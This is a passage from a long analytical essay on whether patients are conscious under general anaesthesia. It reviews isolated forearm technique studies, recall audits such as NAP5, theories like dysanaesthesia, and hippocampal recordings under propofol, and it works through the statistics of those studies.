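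Slow waves are also an imperfect sign that experience has gone. In the sleep studies that Colombo and colleagues cite, people described dreams after 12% to 45% of awakenings from non-REM sleep. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, can have prominent slow waves while awake and conscious. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small area of waking-like activity. The team suggests recording from inside the isolated tissue, or stimulating it with magnetic pulses to see how complex its response is. Where the surgeon has spared the nerve pathway for smell, they also want to find out whether the isolated cortex can tell a familiar odour from an unfamiliar one.

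## Whether patients who answer commands under anaesthesia are conscious

An anaesthetist who keeps the muscle relaxant out of one arm can ask a patient to move that hand if she can hear. Depending on the study, between about one patient in twenty and one in three has responded, and most of those who did remembered nothing of it afterwards. Many researchers treat a response as proof of connected consciousness. Others think these patients are in some intermediate state, partly because they almost never move unless someone tells them to.

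### How the isolated forearm technique works

Michael Tunstall introduced the technique in 1977 to detect wakefulness during caesarean sections. The University of Auckland describes the version used in ConsCIOUS-2, an international study of patients aged 18 to 40:

1. Before the operation, staff check that the patient can follow the commands while awake.
2. The anaesthetist makes her unresponsive in the usual way, then inflates a blood-pressure cuff around one forearm to 50 mmHg above her systolic pressure, so that no blood can pass.
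3. The anaesthetist injects the relaxant into the other arm. It paralyses the rest of her body but doesn't reach the isolated hand.
4. Just before the breathing tube goes in, a researcher says her name and asks her to squeeze. Within ten seconds of the tube passing her vocal cords, the researcher gives a longer series of commands, lasting up to two minutes. A typical follow-up command is to squeeze twice if she has pain.
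5. A device that stimulates the nerves confirms that the hand can still move. The cuff comes off after twenty minutes and goes back on before any further dose of relaxant.

Pandit (2025) explains in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* that the cuff can be removed once the relaxant has bound to muscles elsewhere or left the blood. The hand then stays usable while the rest of the body remains paralysed.

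From the 1980s, Ian Russell used the technique to test whether common drug combinations kept patients unresponsive. In 1993 he tried midazolam with alfentanil, an opioid, and 72% of patients responded. He said the mixture produced "general amnesia" rather than general anaesthesia. In later studies he adjusted the dose to keep a commercial EEG score near the light end of the range recommended for surgery, and some patients still answered.

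Pandit argues that the technique is most useful when the patient does not respond. He says that a patient who neither moves nor answers repeated commands is adequately anaesthetised, however little drug she has received. This claim is too strong if "adequately" means that she feels nothing. Her forearm may be too weak for her to squeeze, and even a patient with a strong grip may be dreaming or may forget the command before she can obey it.

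### Why the rates differ

*Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies of adults published over four decades. It found a much higher response rate than *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues, 2017), which tested patients receiving routine care at six sites. Richard Lennertz then led ConsCIOUS-2, with Robert Sanders as senior author. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *ConsCIOUS2 Study of the Isolated Forearm Technique Commands* lists it as completed with 344 patients, of whom 338 contributed results. The details about pain and recall come from the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022).

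| Study | When researchers gave commands | Responded | Responders who signalled pain | Recalled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linassi and colleagues | At various points from induction to the end of surgery | 393 of 1,131 (35%) | Not pooled | 30 of the 485 patients asked had some recall |
| Sanders and colleagues | After intubation | 12 of 260 (4.6%) | 5 of 12 | None of the 253 patients asked |
| ConsCIOUS-2 | Shortly after intubation, ages 18 to 40 | 37 of 338 (11%) | About half | Nobody recalled the commands; one patient recalled the surgery |

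Much of the gap probably comes from dose. Two anaesthetists on Linassi's team rated the drug regimens without knowing the results, and the team classed 16 of the 34 as light. At least eight of the 22 studies involved caesarean sections, for which doctors traditionally gave small doses to protect the baby. In one of Russell's studies, patients breathed isoflurane at a typical concentration of only 0.3 MAC. About half of people still follow commands near that concentration, even without surgery to rouse them, so I would expect some patients to answer. The recall rate also suggests light anaesthesia. About 6% of the patients who were asked remembered something, at least thirty times the 0.1–0.2% usually quoted for surgery.

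Linassi and colleagues did not find a statistically significant link between light regimens and responses, but they sorted regimens into only two categories, which is a crude measure of dose, and the studies differed in many other ways. Only seven of the 22 studies were randomised trials, and the overall quality was low. The pooled 35% comes from experiments, several of which were designed to find the limits of a drug, so it should not be taken as the chance that any given surgical patient will respond.

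The choice of drug may matter too. After surgery began, the pooled response rate was 18% with inhaled anaesthetics and 48% with intravenous ones. But there were only six intravenous regimens, including Russell's midazolam and alfentanil, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped (8–38% and 24–73%). So the comparison doesn't show that propofol at an ordinary dose is worse than an inhaled anaesthetic at keeping patients unresponsive.

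Repeated testing also raises the count. The 2017 figure comes from commands given shortly after intubation, while many of the older studies asked again and again and counted a patient who answered even once. If a patient has probability *p* of responding to each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one response in *n* tests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 4.6%, nine independent tests would give a rate of about 35%. Real tests aren't independent, since a patient who is lightly anaesthetised at noon is probably still lightly anaesthetised five minutes later. Even so, repeated testing could explain part of the difference between 5% and 35%, without any difference in how deeply patients were anaesthetised at a given moment.

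Intubation is a particularly risky moment. Anaesthetists often induce unconsciousness with a single injection, then wait for the muscle relaxant to work before they pass the tube. By then the concentration of the anaesthetic in the brain may already be falling, and intubation is a strong stimulus. In the 2017 study, half of the responders showed signs of sympathetic activation, the body's stress response, compared with 2.4% of the others. Among patients who weren't on a purely intravenous anaesthetic, breathing an anaesthetic vapour before intubation cut the odds of responding by about 80%. In ConsCIOUS-2, continuous anaesthesia before intubation cut the odds by 57%. The protocol *ConsCIOUS-3* (2022) describes a placebo-controlled trial of whether suppressing noradrenaline, one of the chemicals that arouse the brain, reduces responses after intubation.

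Response rates also differed by age and sex. In the 2017 study, responders were on average 39 years old and non-responders 51. The response rate among patients under 40 was 11%, the same as ConsCIOUS-2 later found in that age group. In ConsCIOUS-2, 13% of women (31 of 232) and 6% of men (6 of 106) responded. The University of Sydney describes this as three times the risk, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 2.7. The raw rates differ by a factor of a little over two, and with only six male responders the true difference could be small or very large. Nobody yet knows the reason for the difference.

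The best estimate is that about 5% of adults having a modern anaesthetic, and 11% of younger adults, will answer a command just after intubation. Good evidence about the hours that follow is much scarcer. The woman having her gallbladder out might have been far less likely to answer twenty minutes after intubation, or her chance of answering might have risen again at the first incision.

### Commands compared with nonsense

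Lightly anaesthetised patients can move a hand without obeying a command. They twitch and grimace, and the sound of a voice might set off a movement whatever the words were. The ConsCIOUS-2 team therefore gave patients nonsense statements as well as commands, and assigned each patient at random to one of four lists. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, the team randomised the order to assess non-specific responses.

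Thirteen patients moved after a command but not after nonsense, and four did the opposite. If the words had made no difference, each of those 17 patients would have been equally likely to fall into either group, like a tossed coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 is

2 × (1 + 17 + 136 + 680 + 2,380) / 2¹⁷ ≈ 0.049,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways of getting zero, one, two, three or four patients in the smaller group. This is the value the team published, and it only just passes the conventional threshold of 0.05. If a single patient had fallen the other way, making the split 12 to 5, the probability would have been 0.14.

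The comparison also gives a rough idea of how many responses were spurious. If non-specific movements are as common after a command as after nonsense, about four of the thirteen command-only responses were coincidences and nine were real. Discounting all 37 responders in the same proportion would lower the rate from 11% to about 8%. That estimate depends on four people, so it could easily be badly wrong, but it suggests that a substantial minority of squeezes aren't responses to the command.

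Some of those squeezes might come from a patient who is having an experience. She agreed beforehand to squeeze when asked, so if she half wakes and hears a voice but can't make out the sentence, she might reasonably guess that she should squeeze. The nonsense control tests whether patients understand what they hear, which requires more than hearing it. Patients who moved after both kinds of statement are especially hard to classify, because they may have been guessing or just twitching.

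### What a squeeze says about experience

To obey a command, a patient has to recognise the words, keep them in mind for a moment and move the correct hand. *Making brain monitoring routine* treats command-following as a sign of preserved cortical processing, unlike movements in response to the incision, which are largely spinal. To answer a question about pain, she also has to consult her own condition. Five of the twelve responders in 2017 signalled pain. The other seven did not, though they should have squeezed again if they had been squeezing automatically at every instruction.

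Neurologists count a person with a brain injury as conscious if they reliably follow commands. The forearm patients' lack of recall is no reason to treat them differently, just as it is no reason to think midazolam patients were unconscious during conversations they later forget. In an extreme case from 1979, Tunstall kept a paralysed woman largely awake and "conversed" with her through hand movements throughout her operation, and it would be perverse to say that she experienced nothing.

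Most responders do much less than that. Squeezing a hand on request is simple, and the patient has practised it shortly before. An anaesthetic might in principle shut down whatever experience requires while still allowing a spoken request to trigger a squeeze, much as seems to happen in sleepwalking. A single squeeze is therefore moderate evidence of experience, while a series of different and appropriate answers is strong evidence. The replies about pain fall in between. A patient who doesn't squeeze after the pain question may be comfortable, or she may again be too deeply anaesthetised to answer.

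If the replies are sincere, they are troubling, because about half of the ConsCIOUS-2 responders, or roughly one in twenty of all the young adults in the study, signalled pain. Surgery hadn't begun, so the breathing tube was probably the cause.

### Dysanaesthesia

Pandit doubts that a response means ordinary wakefulness. In a debate published with Russell and Wang in 2015, he reviewed 31 trials and proposed a numerical scale from no response to movements that patients start themselves to get the researcher's attention. He thinks each kind of response reflects a different degree of unconsciousness. He calls one intermediate state "dysanaesthesia", in which sensation is uncoupled from perception, so the patient registers events neutrally, without pain and sometimes as if they were happening to somebody else. Such a patient might remember something later, but would be anaesthetised well enough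 for surgery.

Russell and Wang replied that the responses don't divide so neatly into types and that the technique prevents patients from showing the higher types. They worried that anaesthetists who dismissed responses would leave more patients awake, and recommended treating any response to command as awareness. This is sensible advice for an operating theatre, where giving more anaesthetic is usually easy, but it doesn't settle what the patient is experiencing.

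Pandit's best evidence is how passive the responders are. Someone who woke up in pain during surgery and could move only one hand would surely wave it about. Patients in the trials he reviewed consistently didn't. Random jerks occurred in 11% of cases and didn't always coincide with painful stimulation. A patient who squeezes when told to and otherwise lies quietly doesn't behave like Scott Smith, who used every muscle he had left to communicate while curare was paralysing him.

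But Smith had no sedative in his blood. Anaesthetics reduce the impulse to act as well as the ability to think, so a patient might be suffering and do nothing about it. The replies about pain are also hard to reconcile with dysanaesthesia, which is supposed to be painless. Pandit could say that these patients resemble people on morphine, who report pain but don't mind it. That may be true of some of them, but a squeeze doesn't show whether a patient minds the pain, and nobody has asked the responders enough questions to find out.

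In his 2025 article, Pandit offers another reason for the lack of unprompted movement, which is that researchers give commands so often that patients have little time to move of their own accord. He expects that some would do so if left alone. If he is right, their passivity is partly a product of the experiment and is weaker evidence about their state of mind. This explanation fits studies with constant commands better than ConsCIOUS-2, where the series of commands after intubation took less than two minutes and the cuff stayed on for twenty minutes. But even in ConsCIOUS-2, an anaesthetist who saw a response could deepen the anaesthesia, and researchers then couldn't see what the patient would otherwise have done next.

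Dysanaesthesia plausibly describes some patients. People under light sedation report detachment, and there is no reason why patients in surgery must be either fully aware or not aware at all. The idea has much weaker support as a general account of forearm responders, because it depends on inferring what they feel from what they fail to do.

### Whether paralysis itself arouses the brain

Patients who receive no relaxant move in response to surgery but not to commands, while patients with one free arm tend to do the reverse. Pandit thinks any theory has to explain this difference. He gave commands every two minutes to 100 unparalysed patients having urological surgery, from induction until they woke up. Twenty-four moved during the operation, but none moved to command. Even while expelling the airway device at the end, they didn't respond until they had woken. Together with a second study,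 he counts 300 unparalysed patients without a single response to command.

Pandit's explanation uses the efference copy, a duplicate of a movement instruction that the brain keeps for its own use. The anatomist Ray Guillery, who taught Pandit, noticed that incoming sensory fibres branch. One branch reaches lower centres that can start a movement immediately. The other carries the sensation up to the cortex, together with a copy of the lower centres' instruction. When the body moves, new sensations return and the cortex compares them with the expected ones. This helps explain why an earthworm shrinks from a touch but not from the same pressure on its skin as it crawls, and why people can't tickle themselves.

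If the sensations match the instruction, the cortex has nothing to do. If they don't, it has to work out what went wrong and send new instructions, and Guillery believed that consciousness arises from this activity. Pandit applies the idea to three kinds of lightly anaesthetised patient:

- In a patient without a relaxant, the incision triggers a jerk. The jerk happens as instructed, the cortex finds no error and she stays unaware.
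- In a fully paralysed patient, the instruction goes out and nothing moves. The cortex sends stronger instructions, which also fail, and the growing mismatch can wake her into a terrifying awareness.
- In a patient with one free forearm, most of the body fails to move, so the mismatch arouses her enough to understand a command. When she squeezes, the movement succeeds, and this stops her from becoming fully awake.

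On this account, muscle relaxants make patients more conscious. Anaesthetists once believed almost the opposite, that paralysis deepens anaesthesia by reducing sensory signals from the muscles, and the "Liverpool technique" combined heavy doses of relaxant with little anaesthetic. Pandit points out that awake volunteers find it distressing to try to move while paralysed. He also cites a British audit in which recalled awareness was far more common among patients who had received relaxants. A spinal or epidural block stops signals in both directions, so no returning sensations conflict with the instruction to move, and patients who have one are usually calm and slightly sedated.

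Pandit concedes that critics could call his hypothesis a "theory of convenience", since he built it to fit patterns that researchers had already observed. He also acknowledges that Guillery's claim about consciousness is controversial, and that forearm patients know someone will speak to them and have practised their answer, which could make them more responsive whatever the relaxant does. By his account, the hypothesis would have little left to explain if paralysed and unparalysed patients turned out to respond alike.

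A later study found one possible exception. Doctors in Japan gave 100 patients remimazolam, a short-acting relative of midazolam, with an opioid but no muscle relaxant, and played them eight commands after inserting an airway device. One woman squeezed when a recorded voice told her to, and squeezed only once when it told her to squeeze twice if she was in pain. She ignored the distractor phrases and remembered nothing. She may have been in pain and lost count, or she may have squeezed whenever she heard the word "squeeze". Her estimated drug concentration was about a third below the average.

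One response in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as 5.5%, which includes the 4.6% found in paralysed patients. The earlier 300 patients are stronger evidence of a difference, because none of them responded, which implies a true rate below about 1%. But the groups weren't alike, because the unparalysed patients had a device that sits above the windpipe, which is less of a shock than a tube passed through the vocal cords.

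There is also a more ordinary explanation for the difference. It takes much less anaesthetic vapour to stop people following commands than to stop them moving when they are cut. So as an anaesthetic gets lighter, an unparalysed patient will usually jerk long before she can understand a sentence. The anaesthetist sees the jerk and gives more drug, as happened with the 24 patients who moved in Pandit's study. A muscle relaxant prevents this warning movement, so a paralysed patient's anaesthetic can become light enough for her to hear and answer. This would also explain why more paralysed patients recall being aware, even if paralysis itself has no arousing effect.

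This doesn't explain everything, because the free forearm should show the same early jerks and seldom does, though opioids may suppress some of them. Pandit also says that the unparalysed patients had anaesthetic levels similar to those in many forearm studies, but that comparison relies partly on EEG scores, which poorly predict whether an individual will respond. The efference-copy hypothesis is interesting, but the difference between the two groups may have a simpler cause, since no one has yet compared them at the same measured dose and with the same stimulus.

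### Experiments that could settle the matter

A larger version of the nonsense test would show how many responses are real. Researchers could ask for different movements, such as one squeeze or two raised fingers, and require a movement for "no" as well as for "yes", so that staying still no longer counted as an answer. They could also ask about something the patient couldn't have known beforehand, such as whether the object in her palm is warm or cold. A run of correct answers would be very hard to attribute to twitching or a practised habit.

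To test the effect of paralysis, researchers would have to give matched patients the same anaesthetic and the same stimulus, and randomly assign them to receive a relaxant or not. A fully paralysed group would be useful too, but those patients couldn't squeeze a hand in response. Blokland, Spyrou and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block*, explored a possible solution by paralysing one forearm in each of four awake volunteers and looking for attempted hand movements in their EEGs. If the method worked under anaesthesia, Pandit's hypothesis would yield a testable prediction after all, which is that at a fixed dose, fully paralysed patients should try to obey more often than patients with only one arm left unparalysed, and unparalysed patients least often. ANZCA, the college of anaesthetists for Australia and New Zealand, has funded a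 related search for an EEG marker of responders among 296 ConsCIOUS-2 patients, though a marker of responding wouldn't by itself be a marker of experience.

Whether passive patients are suffering is harder to test. Researchers could tell patients beforehand to raise a finger if anything distresses them, then give no commands for a few minutes. But once a patient has responded, an anaesthetist can hardly withhold the drug to see whether she complains, and Pandit thinks Tunstall's long conversation with his patient would now be unethical.

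The most direct way to check what a squeeze means would be to ask responders who remember the operation. A study could avoid midazolam, use drugs that impair memory as little as possible, and interview patients as soon as they can talk. If patients who had signalled pain described pain, and those who had signalled no pain described pressure or voices, anaesthetists would have good reason to believe the same signals from patients who forget.

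## What remembering an operation, or remembering nothing, shows

Few patients can describe their own surgery, but estimates of how many vary widely. Researchers who interview every patient find accidental awareness in one or two per 1,000. Hospitals that wait for patients to come forward hear of about one case in 19,000 anaesthetics. Much of the difference comes from how people look for memories, and neither figure measures how many patients had experiences during surgery.

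### Interviews and spontaneous reports

Most interviewers use a version of a questionnaire that Brice, Hetherington and Utting published in 1970. A trial protocol, *The relationship between different bispectral index and the occurrence of dreams*, lists five questions. Interviewers ask what the patient last remembers before going to sleep, what she first remembers on waking, whether she remembers anything in between, whether she dreamed, and whether the dream was pleasant. The first two questions help to separate memories of the operation from memories of the minutes before and after it. Researchers then grade the answers, reserving the top grade for events that staff confirm or that the investigators find convincing without confirmation.

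One interview after surgery isn't enough to find every patient who remembers the operation. Pandit, Wang and Andrade, in *NAP5 Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, describe a study from 2000 in which Sandin and colleagues found six cases of recall in the recovery unit, seven more one to three days later, and another five after one to two weeks. Stopping after the first interview would have missed two thirds of them. The SNAP-1 survey could question patients only once, within 24 hours of surgery. *Design and methodology of SNAP-1* describes a plan to scale up the survey's count using earlier studies with three interviews.

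The wording of the questions matters too. In one study, staff asked patients the day after surgery whether they'd had any problems with the anaesthetic, and only about one in 6,300 mentioned awareness. *Detection method of intraoperative awareness* describes a randomised comparison of Brice's questions with routine quality-control questions in 2,112 patients. Among the men, Brice's questions identified three cases in 508 and the routine questions none in 410. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but it's in the direction expected from the larger studies.

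The fifth National Audit Project, or NAP5, relied on patients to come forward. For a year from June 2012, coordinators covering hospitals in the UK and Ireland forwarded every new report of awareness that reached them, however long ago the operation took place. One patient had waited 62 years to report it, according to the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *NAP5* summary. A panel compared each report with any surviving records. In another chapter of the *NAP5 Report*, Cook and Pandit count 141 of the 300 reports as certain, probable or possible cases. They divide these by an estimated 2.77 million general anaesthetics a year, which gives a rate of 1 in 19,600.

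Awareness was reported in about 1 in 8,200 patients who received a muscle relaxant and 1 in 136,000 who didn't. The second figure is based on only eleven reports, and the first includes patients who were given a relaxant by mistake while still awake, but a seventeenfold difference is too large to be explained by those errors. A case-control study, *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask*, also found that the odds of awareness were 4.6 times as high with relaxants, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 18.

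### Why interviews find so many more cases

If interviews find one case in 600 and NAP5 one in 20,000, about 33 patients have a memory for each one who reports it. Cook and Pandit suggest that patients may stay silent because the experience seems too trivial to mention or because it was too traumatic. One patient who told an interviewer about the experience thought it trivial and didn't want to discuss it further. At the other extreme, some patients in the NAP5 audit had avoided medical care for decades.

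About half of the patients whose cases reached NAP5 described their experience neutrally. In a 2007 study that found its 46 cases by interview, 65% of patients had reacted with fear, panic or helplessness. So the patients who come forward don't seem to be particularly distressed. If patients mostly kept quiet about trivial experiences, the cases that reached NAP5 should be unusually distressing, so triviality can't be the whole explanation.

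Some reports also get lost before they reach an auditor. In the same 2007 study, 85% of the patients had told somebody, but only about half had told hospital staff, and a third of those who told staff or family met with scepticism. If half of patients tell the hospital and half of those reports reach an auditor, that would account for a factor of four, leaving a factor of about eight to explain.

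Interviewers may also count too many cases. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Protocol and methods of NAP5* criticises studies using Brice's questions because they often don't explain how they confirm a case. Several reports that NAP5's panel rejected might have counted as awareness in an interview study. But the panel's strictness can't explain much of the gap. Counting all 471 enquiries the audit received, including the ones it turned away, would raise NAP5's rate only to about 1 in 6,000, still a tenth of the interview figure.

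The remaining explanation is that a direct question can retrieve a faint memory that the patient would never have mentioned, and may occasionally create one. I think the interview rate better estimates how many patients can remember something, while NAP5's rate estimates how many will tell a hospital about it. *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* (Halder, Juel and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a figure of about 1 in 900 for awareness with recall.

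### What patients remember

*5th National Audit Project (NAP5) on accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (2014) reports that 75% of the remembered episodes lasted under five minutes. About two thirds of the episodes happened while patients were going under or coming round, when drug levels change fastest, and one third happened during surgery.

Among the 141 accepted cases, 42% of patients remembered being unable to move, 37% remembered voices or other noise, 21% touch without pain, 21% the breathing tube and 18% pain. Few remembered seeing anything. Some patients remembered only a single sound or sensation. One patient overheard the surgeons discussing where to cut, later repeated what they had said, and was interested rather than upset. Another wanted to scream as the operation began, and afterwards had nightmares and described feeling imprisoned in their own body.

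About half of the patients were distressed at the time. Two thirds of these were upset mainly by paralysis, while 11% named only pain. This is partly because more patients remembered paralysis than pain. But distress was also more common among patients who felt paralysed without pain than among those who felt pain without paralysis, and it was most common (17 of 22) among those who felt both.

Pandit suggests that patients at least recognise pain, but that being unable to move is new to them and feels like entombment. Patients who don't know that anaesthetists use paralysing drugs have to find another explanation. One thought they were having a fatal stroke, and two believed they were already dead. People who understood what was happening often coped better. One patient who felt abdominal pain and couldn't ask for painkillers wasn't much troubled by the paralysis, because "you were supposed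 to be paralysed during the operation".

Volunteers who expect paralysis don't always find it distressing either, although being unable to breathe usually upsets them. Scott Smith knew why he couldn't move, and he remembered choking most vividly. Knowing about the relaxant may therefore remove the fear of death or permanent paralysis without making suffocation bearable.

The length of the episode seems to matter less. Episodes lasted a median of three minutes for distressed patients and one minute for the others, but the durations varied so widely that the difference could be due to chance.

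### Lasting harm

The NAP5 panel judged that 41% of the patients had moderate or severe longer-term harm, such as flashbacks, nightmares or a fear of further surgery. The figure was 79% (55 of 70) among those who had been distressed during the episode and 3% (2 of 68) among the rest. Distress at the time is clearly a warning sign, but the panel usually had only one report per patient. A patient who still had nightmares may have been more likely to describe the episode as terrifying, and a patient who reported on the first day may have developed symptoms later or recovered from early ones.

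Some patients were badly harmed without remembering pain or paralysis. One heard everything in the room, felt a painless incision and described "being alive only in the head". The patient later had a psychotic episode and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Pandit says psychological trauma occurred only in patients who had received relaxants. Both can be true, because a patient who receives a relaxant can be frightened by something other than being unable to move.

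Nobody knows what proportion of aware patients develop PTSD. Studies have reported anything from none to about 70%, and pooled estimates are around 15%. The highest figure comes from a study in which 5 of 7 aware patients developed it, compared with 3 of 25 similar patients who had not been aware. In a later study, 15 of 35 aware patients scored above the cut-off on a symptom checklist, but only 5 had all the symptoms needed for a diagnosis. Surgery can be traumatic without awareness, and about 16% of surgical patients who hadn't been aware also had symptoms. Perhaps one aware patient in seven develops the full disorder, and many more have symptoms that change how they live.

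### False, misplaced and delayed memories

People rebuild a memory each time they recall it, and suggestions can change what they remember. In a classic experiment, participants watched a film of a car crash. Those asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other were more likely than other participants to remember broken glass, though the film showed none. Pandit and colleagues think that spontaneous reports of awareness are unlikely to be false, because patients wouldn't know enough about the sensations of surgery to invent them. This argument is convincing for the patient who repeated the surgeons' conversation, but less so for a patient who remembers only voices, since every patient hears voices before and after the operation. It also doesn't cover reports that follow repeated interviews, and nobody has established whether such interviews ever create false memories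 of awareness.

More often, patients are right about an experience but wrong about its circumstances. According to Pandit, Sury and Palmer in *Reports of AAGA after sedation*, about one in five reports to NAP5 came from patients who had been sedated and were never meant to be fully unconscious. Some patients wake after surgery, before a muscle relaxant has worn off, and believe they were awake during the operation. Patients can also mistake a real experience for a dream. One reported a dream of being paralysed for a few minutes, comfortable and without pain, but according to the records, the vaporiser, which supplies the anaesthetic vapour, had been off for about that long.

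Memories can also surface late. Only 34% of the accepted NAP5 cases were reported on the day of surgery, and 25% were reported a year or more later. Some of these patients may have remembered earlier without saying so, and one had kept quiet for fear of ridicule. But Sandin's team asked its patients the same questions each time, so some of its later cases probably were new memories. *Psychology in the operating theatre* (Wang, Deeprose and colleagues, 2013) describes memories of surgery as fragile and often noticeable only once more vivid memories of the hospital have faded. Waking up in recovery makes more sense to the patient than a few confused seconds on the operating table, so it may be easier to recall at first.

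The controversial theory that people repress traumatic memories and recover them later fits these cases badly, because many of the delayed memories are neutral. In NAP5, late reports were no more distressing than early ones.

Delay makes individual reports harder to judge. In the recovery room, one elderly patient described voices and some pain, but by the next day the patient described the agony of a knife cutting through skin. We can't tell from the report alone whether the patient remembered more as the drugs wore off or filled in a vague memory with what they knew about surgery.

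A patient's memory of an operation is very strong evidence of experience when staff or records confirm a detail that the patient could have learned only during the anaesthetic. The brain could conceivably have stored an overheard phrase unconsciously, so that the patient first experienced it on remembering it, but that is a strained explanation for patients who remember trying to cry so that somebody would notice them. Still, a confirmed memory establishes experience only for the moments it covers. The patient may have felt nothing for the rest of the operation, or may have felt more and forgotten it.

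### How many episodes recall would miss

To compare recall with responses to command, take 10,000 paralysed patients. If 4.6% squeeze a hand when asked shortly after intubation, as in the 2017 forearm study, 460 respond. If interviewers find recall in 0.1%, ten patients remember something. Let *r* be the response rate, *c* the share of responses that involve connected experience and *m* the recall rate. If every patient who remembers something is also one of the conscious responders, the share of connected episodes that recall misses is

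1 − *m* / (*cr*).

If every response is conscious, there are 460 connected episodes, and recall misses 450 of them, or 98%. If only a tenth are conscious, there are 46, and recall misses 36, or 78%. The table repeats the calculation with the upper interview rate and with NAP5's rate for paralysed patients.

| Measure of recall | Patients per 10,000 | Missed if every response is conscious | Missed if a tenth are |
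|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, lower rate (0.1%) | 10 | 98% | 78% |
| Interviews, upper rate (0.2%) | 20 | 96% | 57% |
| NAP5, with a relaxant (1 in 8,200) | 1.2 | 99.7% | 97% |

These percentages are only illustrative because they combine different groups of patients. The forearm study tested people only around intubation, whereas the recall rates cover the whole anaesthetic. If half of the remembered episodes happened at other times, recall at the 0.1% rate would miss 99% or 89% of the episodes after intubation. The figures would be higher still if some patients were conscious but too weak or confused to squeeze. Recall at the 0.1% rate would miss nothing only if about one response in 46 involved experience. Almost every squeeze would then have to be a twitch or an automatic reaction, including the squeezes that answered a question about pain.

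The woman having her gallbladder out is one of the 9,990 patients who remember nothing. If every response is conscious, 450 of these patients had a connected experience, so her lack of memory lowers the chance that she had one from 4.6% to 4.5%. If a tenth of responses are conscious, it lowers the chance from 0.46% to 0.36%. In both cases, she probably had no connected experience just after intubation. The evidence for this is that few patients respond, and her own report adds almost nothing to it.

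Volunteers' reports have the same weakness. Halder and colleagues gave six people a relaxant and enough propofol for deep sedation. None of them remembered anything from the sedation, but the researchers couldn't confirm that they had been unconscious.

NAP5's panel used a scale with three grades for patients who are conscious during surgery but can't recall it afterwards. Because NAP5 was an audit of patients' own accounts, it could find hardly anyone in those grades, however many such patients there were.

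### Studies that would narrow the gap

Finding out what forearm responders remember will take larger studies with repeated Brice interviews. The 2017 study and ConsCIOUS-2 had only 49 responders between them. If 2.2% of responders remember something, as the first calculation implies, researchers would need about 136 responders for a 95% chance of finding one who does. At a response rate of 4.6%, that means testing about 3,000 patients. Comparing responders with non-responders who had received the same drugs would take several times as many. If the responders recalled much more, that would support the view that a squeeze involves experience. Equal rates would be hard to interpret, because the drugs might have erased the memories of both groups.

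To find out why interviews and spontaneous reports give different results, researchers could randomly assign patients either to three interviews or to an easy way of reporting problems themselves. A single panel could judge all the reports without knowing which group each came from. At a rate of one or two cases of awareness per 1,000 patients, each group would need tens of thousands of patients.

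False memories need a different check. Researchers could record the sound in each operating theatre and ask independent judges to match a patient's account to one of several recordings. They could also play each patient a different short message at a known time, so that a correct account would show both what the patient heard and when. These methods would detect invented conversations and memories formed in the recovery room. They would be of little use for checking memories of only pressure or pain, which a recording would not capture.

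## Whether hearing, learning and pain processing under anaesthesia involve experience

A patient who remembers nothing may still have processed much of what happened around her. In May 2026, neurosurgeons at Baylor College of Medicine reported that neurons in the hippocampus of patients under propofol distinguished nouns from verbs while a podcast played. They concluded that the brain can process language without consciousness, but the recordings could also mean that patients hear things during surgery and forget them. Older findings about sounds, suggestions and painful stimuli are open to the same two interpretations.

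### Recording from the hippocampus during surgery

In *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus* (2026), Vigi Katlowitz, Sameer Sheth and colleagues studied people having part of a temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. After the surgeon removed the outer part of the lobe, exposing the hippocampus, the team paused the operation for up to half an hour and inserted a Neuropixels probe, a thin shank that can record hundreds of individual neurons. The patients had agreed to the pause, and the surgeon was going to remove the probed tissue anyway. Of the seven patients, three heard tones and four heard podcasts, according to Nautilus' *Your Brain Can Learn Things When You’re Unconscious* (2026).

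*Nature* has corrected the article twice, in June and September 2026. The online listing for the September *Author Correction* (2026) doesn't describe the change. The most detailed figures are in the team's published replies to its referees, which predate both corrections, so some of those figures may have changed.

In the tone experiment, patients heard 300 short high and low tones, one to three seconds apart. One pitch made up 80% of the sequence and the other 20%. For two patients, the team swapped the common and rare pitches halfway through, so that a neuron that just responded more to high tones wouldn't seem to be detecting rarity. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts patterns into categories, to identify from the neurons' firing which pitch had played and whether it was the rare one.

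Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier identified the pitch about 65% of the time, but it identified rarity at most 53% of the time, and in one of the two patients it did no better than chance over the whole session. It did better, up to 62%, with field potentials, the combined electrical activity of the tissue around the probe. If a classifier is right with probability *a*, and its errors are evenly balanced, each answer carries

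1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

bits of information. That is about 0.07 bits per tone for pitch and 0.003 for rarity, compared with 1 bit for a perfect answer. The hippocampus as a whole may carry far more, since the probe sampled a tiny fraction of its neurons, but the measured effect is very small.

Over about ten minutes, the classifier got better at detecting rare tones and worse at identifying pitch. The researchers first called this learning. The referees pointed out that the depth of anaesthesia might have drifted, or that the neurons might have adapted, responding less to a repeated sound. The researchers had no record of the depth monitor's readings during the experiment. They replied that the patients had been under stable anaesthesia for hours, and that their software had detected no change in which neurons they were recording. But they replaced "learning" in the title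 with "plasticity", and conceded that adaptation might explain the decline in pitch information.

The tone experiment is poor evidence that the patients heard anything, because detecting a rare tone probably requires very little processing. The team trained a small artificial network only to tell the two pitches apart, but its activity also distinguished rare tones from common ones. Hardly anyone would attribute experience to such a network. *Automatic Sensory Predictions* describes recordings in which rats' brains responded more to a changed tone than to a repeated one during waking, REM sleep and non-REM sleep.

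### Word meaning and prediction

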